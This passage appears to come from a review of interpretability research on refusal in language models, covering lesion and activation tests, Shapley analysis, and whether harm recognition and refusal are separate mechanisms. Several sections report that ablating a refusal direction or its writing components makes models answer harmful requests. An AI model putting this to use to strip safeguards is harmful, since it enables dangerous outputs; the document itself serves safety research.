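They agree with the Yoshiharas that "necessary and sufficient" is ambiguous when applied to groups of neurons, because the neurons whose loss stops a behaviour may not be the ones whose activation causes it. For example, one could argue that activating either of a pair of neurons in fruit flies is enough to start feeding, but that stopping it requires silencing both. Many components can write to a refusal direction, so calling the direction necessary and sufficient doesn't establish which components are needed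 for refusal or which are enough to cause it.

Grace Lindsay's essay in The Transmitter, *Claims of necessity and sufficiency*, argues more generally that sufficiency always depends on the state of the rest of the system. Activating a brain area may cause a behaviour in one experiment but not in another because the areas that receive its signals are in a different state. Likewise, the six heads in the language model caused a refusal with one set of prompts, but might not with a different system prompt.

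In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, Gomez-Marin objects to inferring an explanation from an intervention. He argues that an experimenter who activates a circuit "re-produces" the natural behaviour in a particular context rather than producing it. The natural behaviour may arise in some other way.

### OR circuits and AND circuits

In the two small circuits from Heimersheim and Nanda, the model that refuses if either head is active is an OR circuit, and the model that refuses only if both are active is an AND circuit. A truth table lists everything they can do:

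| Head A | Head B | OR circuit | AND circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Complies | Complies |
| On | Off | Refuses | Complies |
| Off | On | Refuses | Complies |
| On | On | Refuses | Refuses |

On a harmful request, both heads are active in each model (the bottom row). Removing one head moves the model to a middle row, which stops the refusal in the AND circuit but not in the OR circuit. Removing heads one at a time therefore identifies both heads in the AND circuit and neither in the OR circuit.

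On a harmless request, both models start in the top row. Activating one head moves them to a middle row again, but this time only the OR model refuses. Activating heads one at a time therefore identifies both heads in the OR circuit and neither in the AND circuit. Taken together, the six Llama-2 heads behaved like one input to an OR circuit whose other input is unknown.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that most current circuit-finding methods rely on removal tests, so they cannot fully recover OR circuits. It also describes a third type, the ADDER, in which each input contributes its own amount.

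An ADDER circuit can look like an OR or an AND circuit if the researcher only counts refusals. Suppose heads A and B each add 6 points to a model's tendency to refuse. If the model refuses at 5 points, either head is enough, as in an OR circuit. If it refuses at 10, it needs both, as in an AND circuit. Measuring points instead of refusals would show that removing either head lowers the total by 6 in both cases. The Llama-2 heads may work this way, since at normal strength they only made the model cautious.

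A component can also appear sufficient because it comes late in the model. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and produces "Prize". Copying the neuron's activation into a run on a different prompt is enough to produce "Prize", because that activation already includes the information the head moved. Similarly, a late component could be sufficient for refusal without detecting harm itself.

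### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined if it has several causes, each of which would have been enough to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the standard example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and shatter it. Either rock alone would have broken it. So if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to break.

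Ablating one component at a time relies on the same definition of a cause and can lead to the same odd conclusion. Mueller argues that if models encode some behaviours more redundantly than others, researchers who use this method will systematically miss the components behind the more redundant ones.

In a second version, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller counts backup heads as an example. The Llama-2 experiment doesn't distinguish between the two cases. The other routes to refusal may have been active all along or may have taken over when the researchers silenced the six heads. To find out, the researchers would have had to compare the other components' activity with and without the lesion.

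Mueller recommends testing both removal and activation, and counting a component as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour. He also recommends varying the test inputs, because a neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms may look interchangeable if every test question concerns countries. In the Llama-2 experiment, all 16 dangerous requests named a dangerous object and asked how to make it, so a head that detects dangerous objects and one that detects requests for dangerous instructions could both have responded to every request.

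Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in neural networks usually add up, so each has a measurable effect, though a refusal rate may not show it.

### Three parts that all look idle

Redundancy gets harder to detect when one of the routes needs several parts. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request if part A is intact, or if parts B and C are both intact. The possible lesions have these results:

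| Parts removed | Result |
|---|---|
| A | Refuses |
| B | Refuses |
| C | Refuses |
| B and C | Refuses |
| A and B | Complies |
| A and C | Complies |
| A, B and C | Complies |

A researcher who removes A, B and C one at a time sees no change and may conclude that refusal depends on none of them. Activating them one at a time shows that A matters but still misses B and C. The researcher has to test combinations to find that all three matter.

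The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, uses results like these to give each part a share of the credit. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* compares this to splitting the energy bill of a shared office, where an equal split would be simple but unfair because some people use more energy than others.

To calculate Shapley values here, start with all three parts off and switch them on one at a time. The part that makes the model start refusing gets the credit for that order. There are six possible orders:

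| Order | Part that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, C, B | A |
| B, A, C | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, B, A | B |

A gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. B and C each get it once, so theirs are 1/6. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* gives the general formula for part i in a system of n parts:

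γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all n! orders. S is the set of parts already on when part i is turned on, and v is the system's performance with a given set of parts on. Here v is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

Interchangeable parts always get equal shares, and a part that never makes a difference gets zero. But a part can also get zero if it promotes refusal in some combinations and suppresses it in others, and the two effects cancel out.

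Shapley values also leave out how the parts work together. Suppose a second model refuses only if A and at least one of B and C are intact. Going through the six orders again gives A, B and C the same values as before: 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. But in this model A is necessary and not sufficient, because removing it alone stops refusal and activating it alone does not cause refusal. In the first model, A was sufficient but not necessary.

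### Lesioning many combinations

In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin tested an early method for learning from combined lesions. They used a network of ten neurons that they had designed to mislead researchers. Lesioning one neuron at a time missed three neurons that were redundant. Scoring neurons by how closely their activity tracked the network's performance gave a high score to one that had no effect on performance.

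Their method gives each neuron a weight, adds up the weights of the intact neurons, and uses a curve to convert the total into a predicted performance. It adjusts the weights and the curve until the predictions match the results of a sample of lesions. The network had 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of damaged and intact neurons, and the method needed only 64 of them. On 230 test lesions, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.9978.

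In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) used a similar approach on networks that controlled simulated agents. The approach predicted the effects of combined lesions significantly better than predictions based on single lesions did. They concluded that even simple nervous systems need this kind of analysis.

Different sets of weights can predict the same results. In the first three-part model, weights of 0.5 for A and 0.25 each for B and C predict every result if the model refuses whenever the total is at least 0.5. Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 do equally well with a threshold of 0.4. The Shapley formula, by contrast, gives only one set of values. *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, a method based on this formula.

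The main problem is the amount of computation required. An exact calculation needs the result of every combination of lesions. Three parts have 8 combinations, but the 1,024 heads of Llama-2 7B have 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.

The usual remedy is to average over a random sample of orders. In the first three-part model, 1,000 random orders would estimate A's value with a standard error of √(2/3 × 1/3 / 1,000), or about 0.015. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* used 1,000 orders for each region and found that the resulting values had a correlation of 1 with those from 10,000 orders.

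Sampling makes the calculation possible for a language model, but it still takes a lot of computation. Each order of Llama-2's heads requires about 1,000 lesioned versions of the model, so 1,000 orders require about a million, and each version has to answer a set of requests. The scores are also hard to interpret, because half the other heads are off on average when a head's turn comes in a random order, and a model missing half its heads probably writes nonsense. Much of a head's score could then reflect how it affects a broken model.

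Using fewer and larger parts reduces the computation needed. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the language model Mixtral 8x7B. The parts were its 256 experts, which are alternative MLP blocks from which the model selects a few for each token, and they found that some experts were redundant. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* used 150 brain areas as parts, plus one for the rest of the brain. Researchers can choose which combinations of parts to damage in a language model, but stroke studies are limited to the combinations found in their patients.

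### Activating a route the model does not use

Single removals can miss parts that matter, while activation can implicate parts that normally do nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that simply outputs the number it receives. It has three neurons between input and output:

- Neuron 1 holds the input, but the output ignores it.
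- Neuron 2 always holds 0, although the output would respond to it if it changed.
- Neuron 3 holds the input and passes it on.

The output is 2 × neuron 2 + neuron 3. An input of 1 gives the activations (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Suppose a researcher copies activations from the run with input 5 into the run with input 1, but only along the diagonal direction between neurons 1 and 2. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

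The copying used a difference in neuron 1, which does not affect the output, to activate neuron 2, which was dormant. Neuron 3, which normally carries the input, still holds 1, so the intervention only appears to have found the direction that carries the input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. They gave it sentences that introduce two people, Mary and John, and break off just as John hands something over, so that the right next word is "Mary". They then used an optimisation method to search for a direction that encodes the order of the two names, and copied activations along it between sentences with opposite orders. If the direction really encodes the order, this should reduce the model's preference for the right name. They repeated the test after removing the part of the direction that later computation ignores:

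| Location of the direction | Fall in preference for the right name | Fall without the ignored part |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. In the second test, the residual stream direction kept most of its effect, while the MLP direction lost most of its own. Copying the entire MLP activation raised the preference for the right name by 8%. A large effect from one direction in a block is suspicious when the whole block does not have a large effect.

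In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who invented the search method, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as discoveries about how the network represents information. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because copying along the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, since several components often share a task and three shifts of that size could change the answer.

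Wu and colleagues also apply the test to neuron 3 in the small network, which everyone agrees is the real route. Copying neuron 3 alone changes the output from 1 to 5. After they remove the part that the output does not depend on, the output reaches only 1.8, so the real route would also count as an illusion under this test.

This counterexample depends on the length of the direction. Removing part of a direction makes it shorter, and Wu and colleagues leave it short. Makelov and colleagues define copying along directions of length 1, and scaling the shortened direction back up to that length makes the output 5 again. But the same happens with the misleading diagonal direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the real route from the dormant one in this network, and the example doesn't settle the argument.

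Researchers disagree partly because they want to know different things. If activating a normally inactive pathway makes a model refuse, that is a real discovery for someone who wants to control the model, but a false positive for someone who wants to know what makes it refuse ordinary harmful requests.

The refusal direction is probably less exposed to this problem than the MLP direction because it is a difference between averages. It also lies in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think such illusions are less likely. The result for the six Llama-2 heads at double strength is less secure, because the heads may never write that strongly on real requests.

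### Does a successful edit show where a behaviour is?

Researchers often support a claim about where a behaviour is located by editing that place and showing that the behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warns that a successful edit does not show that the place is necessary for the behaviour or the best place to edit. One explanation, from Makelov and colleagues, is that a small change to a model's weights can alter a fact by activating a dormant pathway, even if the model did not store the fact there.

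Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They trained a simple classifier on each head's activations to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads whose classifiers did best. Shifting each selected head's output along the difference between its average activations for true and false answers made the model's answers more truthful. The same procedure on 16 random sets of 16 heads often had no noticeable effect, and the difference between selected and random heads was significant (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

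The apparently strong evidence that the selected heads are special weakened when Wang and Veitch used training to search for the best possible edit at each location, instead of relying on the difference between averages. With these optimised edits, the selected heads did about as well as training that could change the attention output weights throughout the model, but the random heads often did equally well.

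They also optimised edits to 24 randomly chosen heads, one head at a time, and five of these edits were as effective as the wider training. None of those five heads had stood out in the classifier search for truthfulness. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads could each control truthfulness on this test, so a successful edit to any one head is weak evidence of where truthfulness is located.

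The result is a strong reason for caution about optimised edits, but a weaker one for caution about simpler edits. A search for the best edit can write new information into almost any head whose output later layers use, so it tests what a head could be made to do. Copying a head's normal output from another run comes closer to testing what the head already does. Wang and Veitch are cautious even about the simple edits, because they used the same activations to choose the heads and to design the edits. A head with a weak signal would get a noisy edit, which could fail because of the noise alone.

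The Llama-2 experiment is closer to the simple kind. Copying outputs from runs on dangerous requests, one head at a time in layers 5 to 10, had a strong effect for only a few heads. This is some evidence that those heads normally carry a refusal signal, but it does not rule out that an optimised edit to many other heads could also make the model refuse.

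## Can refusal be separated from recognising harm, and one kind of refusal from another?

When a model answers a harmful request, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases. If recognising harm and refusing depend on different parts of the model, it should be possible to impair either one without affecting the other.

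### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, noticed that refusal depends heavily on the formatting tokens between the request and the reply. They therefore compared a model's activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token before the reply. The whole request is available at both tokens.

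Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a signal that separates the two groups could track either harm or refusal. The team used the models' mistakes to tell these apart. At the last token of the request, activations for harmful requests that a model answered were closer to those for other harmful requests, and activations for harmless requests that it refused were closer to those for other harmless ones. At the last token before the reply, activations instead grouped by whether the model went on to refuse or answer.

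This resembles a double dissociation, since one kind of mistake shows a harm signal without refusal and the other shows refusal without a harm signal. But these are only correlations between activations and behaviour, like those from a brain scan. The harm signal at the end of the request may also partly reflect wording. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the instruction's last token largely explained the harm readings at that position in 71 of 75 training runs. If harmful requests in a dataset tend to end in a full stop and harmless ones in a question mark, the harm direction will partly measure punctuation.

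### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harm direction from the last token of the request and a refusal direction from the last token before the reply. Adding either one made versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests. To find out whether the two directions do the same thing, the team described a request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". These were the typical answers:

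| Request | Intervention | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add harm direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract harm direction | No |
| Harmful | Add refusal direction | No |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harm direction changes how the model assesses the request, while the refusal direction triggers words of refusal without changing that assessment.

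The last row exposes a weakness in this argument. If the refusal direction had left the model's assessment intact and the model had reported it, the model would still have answered "Certainly" to the harmful request, but it answered "No". The team treats this "No" as a refusal, but treats the "No" after a harmless request as a sign that the assessment was intact. A reader raised this ambiguity in a forum discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and one of the researchers confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test was the rate of "No" answers. Neutral options such as "A" and "B" would make the test easier to interpret.

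The test rules out the idea that both directions measure a single tendency to refuse. Both cause refusals on ordinary requests, but in the test one pushes the answer towards "Certainly" and the other towards "No".

This is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require an intervention that changes the assessment of harm but spares refusal. None of these experiments showed that, and the harm direction changes both. The team's other main result is a second single dissociation in the same direction. Further training made models accept harmful requests but left their internal harm signal almost unchanged, so refusal can change while harm recognition survives.

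A later attempt to replicate the finding about harm had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, added a harm direction to two models and counted how many of their judgements flipped. In Qwen2.5-14B, 33% flipped. In Llama-3.1-8B, 23% flipped at first, but none did in a rerun that matched the size of the intervention to a random-direction control.

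### What an angle can and cannot show

Researchers often support claims of separate mechanisms by measuring the angle between two directions. The cosine of the angle is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions in Llama 2, and Reblitz-Richardson found 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI.

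The cosine between the harm and refusal directions depends on where researchers measure them. The figure of 0.16 compares harm at the end of the request with refusal at a later token. When Reblitz-Richardson took both directions from the end of the request, the cosine was 0.977, largely because the two came from overlapping sets of requests. During the model's written reasoning, it was 0.49. *HARC* (2026) found that the cosine in Llama-3.1-8B also changes with depth, peaking around layer 12 and falling in the late layers.

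Even a stable cosine of zero would not show that refusal is independent of harm. Suppose a model's activation has two coordinates, harm and refusal, whose axes are at right angles. A harmful request has the activation (5, 0) after an early layer. A later layer copies the harm value into the refusal coordinate, giving (5, 5), and the model refuses.

- Removing the refusal coordinate at the end leaves (5, 0). The model no longer refuses but still represents the harm.
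- Removing the harm coordinate before the copying step leaves (0, 0). The model loses both.

In this model refusal depends entirely on harm. Its two lesions also produce the one-way pattern that Zhao and colleagues found.

Joad and colleagues give a real example of directions that are nearly at right angles but not independent. They calculated one direction from harmful requests that a model refused and another from harmless requests that it wrongly refused. The cosine between them was about 0.10, yet removing a direction of the first kind almost eliminated wrongful refusals.

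### Lesions to harm and to refusal

Ablating a direction is a better test of whether two functions are separate than measuring the angle between their directions. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), ablating a harm direction at one middle layer substantially reduced refusals and left the replies coherent. The same ablation at layer 4 or layer 30 reduced refusals by only 5 to 8 percentage points. The experiment did not test whether the model could still identify harmful requests, so it shows only part of the ablation's effect.

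Reblitz-Richardson made the opposite lesion, removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. The refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgements changed by only two percentage points. This is the pattern expected if refusal comes after the assessment of harm, although the starting rate of 25% left little refusal to remove, and judging right from wrong is not quite the same as recognising harm.

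The separation between refusal and moral judgement did not hold in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing refusal lowered accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%. Accuracy was about 75% after random lesions of the same size. Stronger lesions of refusal lowered accuracy further. Either refusal and moral judgement share something in Llama that they don't share in OLMo, or the lesion in Llama removed more than its target.

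Another experiment by Reblitz-Richardson supports the first explanation. It used 42 pairs of matched OLMo requests that called for opposite moral judgements. Copying activations from one request to the other shifted the model's internal signals for both refusal and moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson then restricted the copying to a few directions that carry moral content, and measured how much of each shift remained:

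| Moral directions copied | Shift in moral judgement | Shift in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Moral judgement drew on more and more of the moral content, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Copying a single harm direction gave 33%. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend on a fairly narrow signal of harm and on information outside the moral directions, rather than on everything the model represents about right and wrong. This evidence is only suggestive, because the confidence interval for the difference between the two shifts included zero.

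In Llama, the same kind of copying preserved 85% of the shift in refusal and 79% of the shift in moral judgement. If both draw on the same broad content, that could help explain why a lesion to refusal also damaged moral judgement.

If a model refuses because it has recognised harm, a lesion that stops it recognising harm will also stop the refusal. Recognition and refusal could therefore be separate processes even if experiments find only half of a double dissociation, with lesions that stop refusal but leave recognition intact. Finding the other half, where refusal survives the loss of recognition, requires testing refusals that don't depend on recognising harm, such as refusals to reveal hidden instructions.

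### Refusing harm and refusing questions about the model

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared these two kinds of refusal in the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. It used three sets of prompts: requests for harmful content, questions about the model itself (for example, about its system prompt or safety rules), and ordinary factual questions.

They used a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features at layer 20 of the model's 42 layers. For each kind of refusal, they picked the 250 features most closely tied to the difference between those prompts and ordinary questions, then set them to zero:

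| Features ablated | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-content features | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% |

The model never refused the ordinary questions, and ablating random features made no difference. The effects cross over, so a single shared resource cannot explain them. This appears to be the clearest double dissociation between two kinds of refusal.

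Each cell had only 10 to 20 prompts. Even if a model refuses 20 of 20 prompts, its true refusal rate could be as low as 83%, so the label "spared" is uncertain. The differences between the lesions are harder to dismiss, because with 20 prompts per cell, a gap as large as the one between 55% and 95% would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

A more serious problem is that the percentages come from matching phrases. Khindkar and Povarova also had a judge model score how far each reply complied, from 0 to 5. The table shows the average change after each lesion, with its 95% confidence interval:

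| Features ablated | Harmful requests | Questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-content features | +0.85 (0.30 to 1.50) | +0.05 (−0.25 to 0.35) |
| Self-reference features | +0.05 (0.00 to 0.15) | +0.20 (−0.15 to 0.55) |

The first lesion clearly increased compliance with harmful requests. The second had no clear effect on compliance with either kind of request, so by this measure the result is a single dissociation.

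The judge's labels explain the disagreement. Before the second lesion, it labelled 65% of the replies to questions about the model as formal refusals and 35% as deflections, which avoid the question without openly declining to answer. Afterwards, 40% were formal refusals, 50% were deflections and 10% were neither. Most replies still withheld the information, but in words the phrase matcher missed. Compliance may also be hard to increase on these questions, because a model can't recite hidden instructions it doesn't have.

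### A separation that leaks

Khindkar and Povarova repeated the lesions at layers 9 and 31. At layer 9, ablating harmful-content features had almost no effect on compliance with harmful requests (+0.05). At layer 31, it raised that compliance by 0.75, but it also raised compliance on questions about the model by 0.65 (interval 0.05 to 1.35). This unintended effect was larger than the effect that ablating the self-reference features had on the same questions at any of the three layers.

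The researchers consider whether the model has a separate circuit for each kind of refusal or two detectors that feed one shared refusal stage. They favour separate circuits because the two sets of features take effect at different depths.

A shared later stage would explain the leak at least as well. Two detectors could be separate at layer 20 and feed the same refusal mechanism by layer 31. The layer-31 features suggest this, since the leading "harmful-content" features there respond to apologies and warnings, which could occur in any refusal. The layer-20 lesions may therefore have separated the reasons for refusing but not the mechanism that produces the refusal.

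Clamping the harmful-content features to their usual level for harmful prompts made the model refuse 8 of 50 ordinary questions (16%). Clamping the self-reference features produced 7 refusals (14%), and clamping random features produced none in 150 trials. Activating either set of features can therefore cause refusals, but in most cases it is not sufficient.

The wording of these refusals differed. When the prompt was about learning Spanish, clamping the harmful-content features produced a warning that this was "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor", while clamping the self-reference features produced a reply that, as a language model, it could not personally learn anything.

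The researchers also added the direction that separates harmful from ordinary prompts to questions about the model. The model still refused at least 80% of them, but its use of words about danger, illegality and refusal rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave rates between 1.1 and 2.2. Adding a self-reference direction to harmful requests had a much smaller effect. The harm direction can therefore change the stated reason for a refusal without changing the decision, so a lesion that alters the wording can be mistaken for one that removes the decision to refuse.

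### Refusal when the model can use tools

The same request can also lead to different behaviour in different settings. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in settings with tools, such as a program for sending email or deleting files. All eight refused less often when the model was told to act through tools. Four of them show the range:

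| Model | Refusals in conversation | With tools visible, told to reply in prose | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

The models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless tool requests. A harm direction calculated from conversations ranked a random harmful tool request above a random harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. But at the same harm reading, models were less likely to refuse a tool request than a conversational one, so the threshold for refusal was higher with tools.

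Rodríguez and colleagues then removed a refusal direction gradually. With λ for the dose, the lesion is

x′ = x − λ r̂ r̂ᵀx

A dose of 0 changes nothing, and a dose of 1 is ordinary directional ablation. Among requests that a model refused both with tools and in conversation, refusal with tools failed at lower doses.

This is a single dissociation, and one shared mechanism could produce it. Suppose a harmful request produces 8 units of a refusal signal, and the model needs 2 units to refuse in conversation but 6 to refuse with tools:

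| Dose | Signal left | Conversation | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | Refuses | Complies |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | Complies | Complies |

A researcher who tested only the middle dose might conclude that the two settings use different mechanisms, although they differ only in their thresholds.

The estimated thresholds support this interpretation. In all eight models, the threshold with tools fell within the range of harm readings for harmful requests, so even a small drop in the reading could push some requests below it. In five models, the conversational threshold was below the whole range. Rodríguez and colleagues call the dose result only suggestive, partly because a direction may fit one setting better than the other. The scoring also differed, with a judge model rating conversations and a program checking whether the model had called the harmful tool.

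Their evidence for separate parts comes from lesions to neurons. For each setting, the team selected the neurons that contributed more to the harm signal there than in the other setting, then replaced their activity with its average on harmless requests. In all seven models without separate experts, replacing a setting's neurons affected its harm signal more than replacing the other setting's neurons or a matched random set. This crossover double dissociation also held on requests that the team had not used to select the neurons.

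Attention heads did not show the same pattern consistently. More importantly, the lesion scores measured the effect on the harm signal, not on refusal. The models could use partly different neurons to detect harm in the two settings and still pass the result to the same refusal stage. The neuron and dose results are therefore evidence about different steps, and neither shows that refusal has two separate mechanisms.

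### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues compared eleven categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some covered harmful requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crimes. Others covered requests that were incomplete, needed abilities the model lacked, or treated the model as human. One covered harmless requests that models tend to refuse wrongly.

The team calculated a separate direction for each category. In Gemma, directions for different categories mostly had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, while directions from different samples of the same category typically had cosines above 0.95. The categories therefore differ by much more than sampling noise.

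The similarities are harder to interpret, because ten of the eleven directions used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison. Suppose two categories have average activations μ₁ and μ₂, the harmless prompts have average ν, and all three are at right angles and have length 1. Then

cos(μ₁ − ν, μ₂ − ν) = 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

The two categories have nothing in common in this example, but subtracting the same harmless average from both gives them a cosine in the middle of the observed range. A shared refusal component could give the same value.

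Most of the directions, when added at high strength, made the models refuse almost everything, harmful or not. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, with which Llama refused only 65% of harmful prompts and Qwen only 50%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act like a single control for refusal. But most of them pushed refusal close to 100%, which could hide differences between them. At a lower strength in Llama, refusals of harmful requests ranged from 46% to 60% depending on the direction, compared with 44% when none was added. This suggests that the effects are broadly similar but not identical.

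Ablation gives better evidence of a shared component. The team removed each category's direction in turn, then removed one calculated from a mixture of all eleven categories. The table shows some of the results, as the percentage of previously refused harmful prompts that the model no longer refused:

| Source of the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
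| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Treating the model as human | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Mixture of all eleven | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction probably works better because averaging keeps what the categories have in common and dilutes what is specific to each. Suppose category i's direction is s + uᵢ, where s is shared by all categories and uᵢ is specific to category i, and suppose these parts all have the same length and are at right angles to each other. Removing category 1's direction from the activation s + u₂ subtracts half of s + u₁. Half of s remains, which might be enough for a refusal. Removing the average of all the directions subtracts all of s.

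Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% in four categories unrelated to safety. This would be a single dissociation between safety and other refusals, but it is hard to reconcile with the first row of the table, where removing the core safety direction had little effect in any model. The difference between the mixed direction and the separate ones is better supported, because it is large in all three models.

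A comparison of sparse-autoencoder features also suggests a shared core. For each category, the team listed the 1,000 features in a given layer of Gemma that fired more often on refused prompts than on answered harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 of them, depending on the layer, appeared in all eleven lists. The size of this core is uncertain. Only about 90 features are active at a time in such an autoencoder, so lists of 1,000 may include many that hardly ever fire, and ties between those features could inflate the overlap.

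The directions differ more clearly in the kind of refusal they produce. In Gemma, adding the direction for requests that treat the model as human made all 25 tested refusals cite the model's limited abilities, while adding the core safety direction made all 25 cite safety or ethics. The contrast was weaker in Llama, where the first direction also produced safety refusals most often. As in Khindkar and Povarova's experiment, the model can still refuse but give a different reason.

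Refusals of harmless requests may be less uniform than refusals of harmful ones. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing one direction, which was consistent across tasks, reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The activations for refused harmless requests lay among those for answered requests of the same task. But the harmless requests in the ablation test had a refusal rate of 0% before the direction was removed, so the test could not show whether removing it affects refusals of harmless requests.

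Refusals unrelated to safety may also involve more than one dimension. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that even five dimensions did not fully capture refusal in general contexts in Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-3B. A shared component can therefore be important to many kinds of refusal without accounting for all the differences between them.

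## If refusal is spread over many parts, can it still have a location?

Saying that refusal has a location in a model can mean either that one direction in the residual stream carries the refusal signal or that one set of components produces it. Arditi and colleagues found evidence for the first claim, but this does not establish the second, because many components can write to the same direction.

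Radio works in a similar way. Jamming a frequency blocks every station that uses it but doesn't show where the transmitters are. Switching off one transmitter leaves the others broadcasting.

### One direction, many writers

As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, an MLP neuron adds one fixed vector w to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation a. Its contribution along the refusal direction is therefore

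a × r̂ᵀw

With r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), a neuron with w = (0.5, 1) and an activation of 3 contributes 3 × (0.3 + 0.8) = 3.3 units. A neuron with w = (4, −3) contributes nothing at any activation, because its vector is perpendicular to r̂. Few vectors are exactly perpendicular to r̂, so almost every neuron writes to it a little.

Suppose 20 components each write 1 unit along the direction, and the model refuses at 12 units or more. Removing the direction lowers the total from 20 to 0, so the model complies. Removing one component leaves 19, so the model still refuses. Stopping the refusal requires removing nine components, and any nine will work. In this example, the direction is necessary for refusal, but no single component is.

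### Which components write the refusal direction?

Siu and colleagues looked for the components that add the refusal direction to the residual stream in four models. In each model, they chose the layer where removing the direction from the stream had the largest effect. Everything in the stream at that point comes from the token embedding and the attention and MLP blocks of earlier layers, a total of 27 to 39 components depending on the model. The team removed the direction from each component's output separately, before that output entered the stream. When they did this to all the components, the models gave harmful replies to 83–96% of the test requests.

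The team then let components write normally again, one at a time, each time choosing the one that made the least difference. They stopped when freeing any other component would have lowered the rate of harmful replies by more than five percentage points. They chose the components on 463 requests and tested the result on 512 others. In the table, 100% is the effect of removing the direction from the residual stream itself:

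| Model | Components in the set | Share of upstream components | Effect of the set | Effect of all the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 13 of 27 | 48% | 88% | 1.6% |
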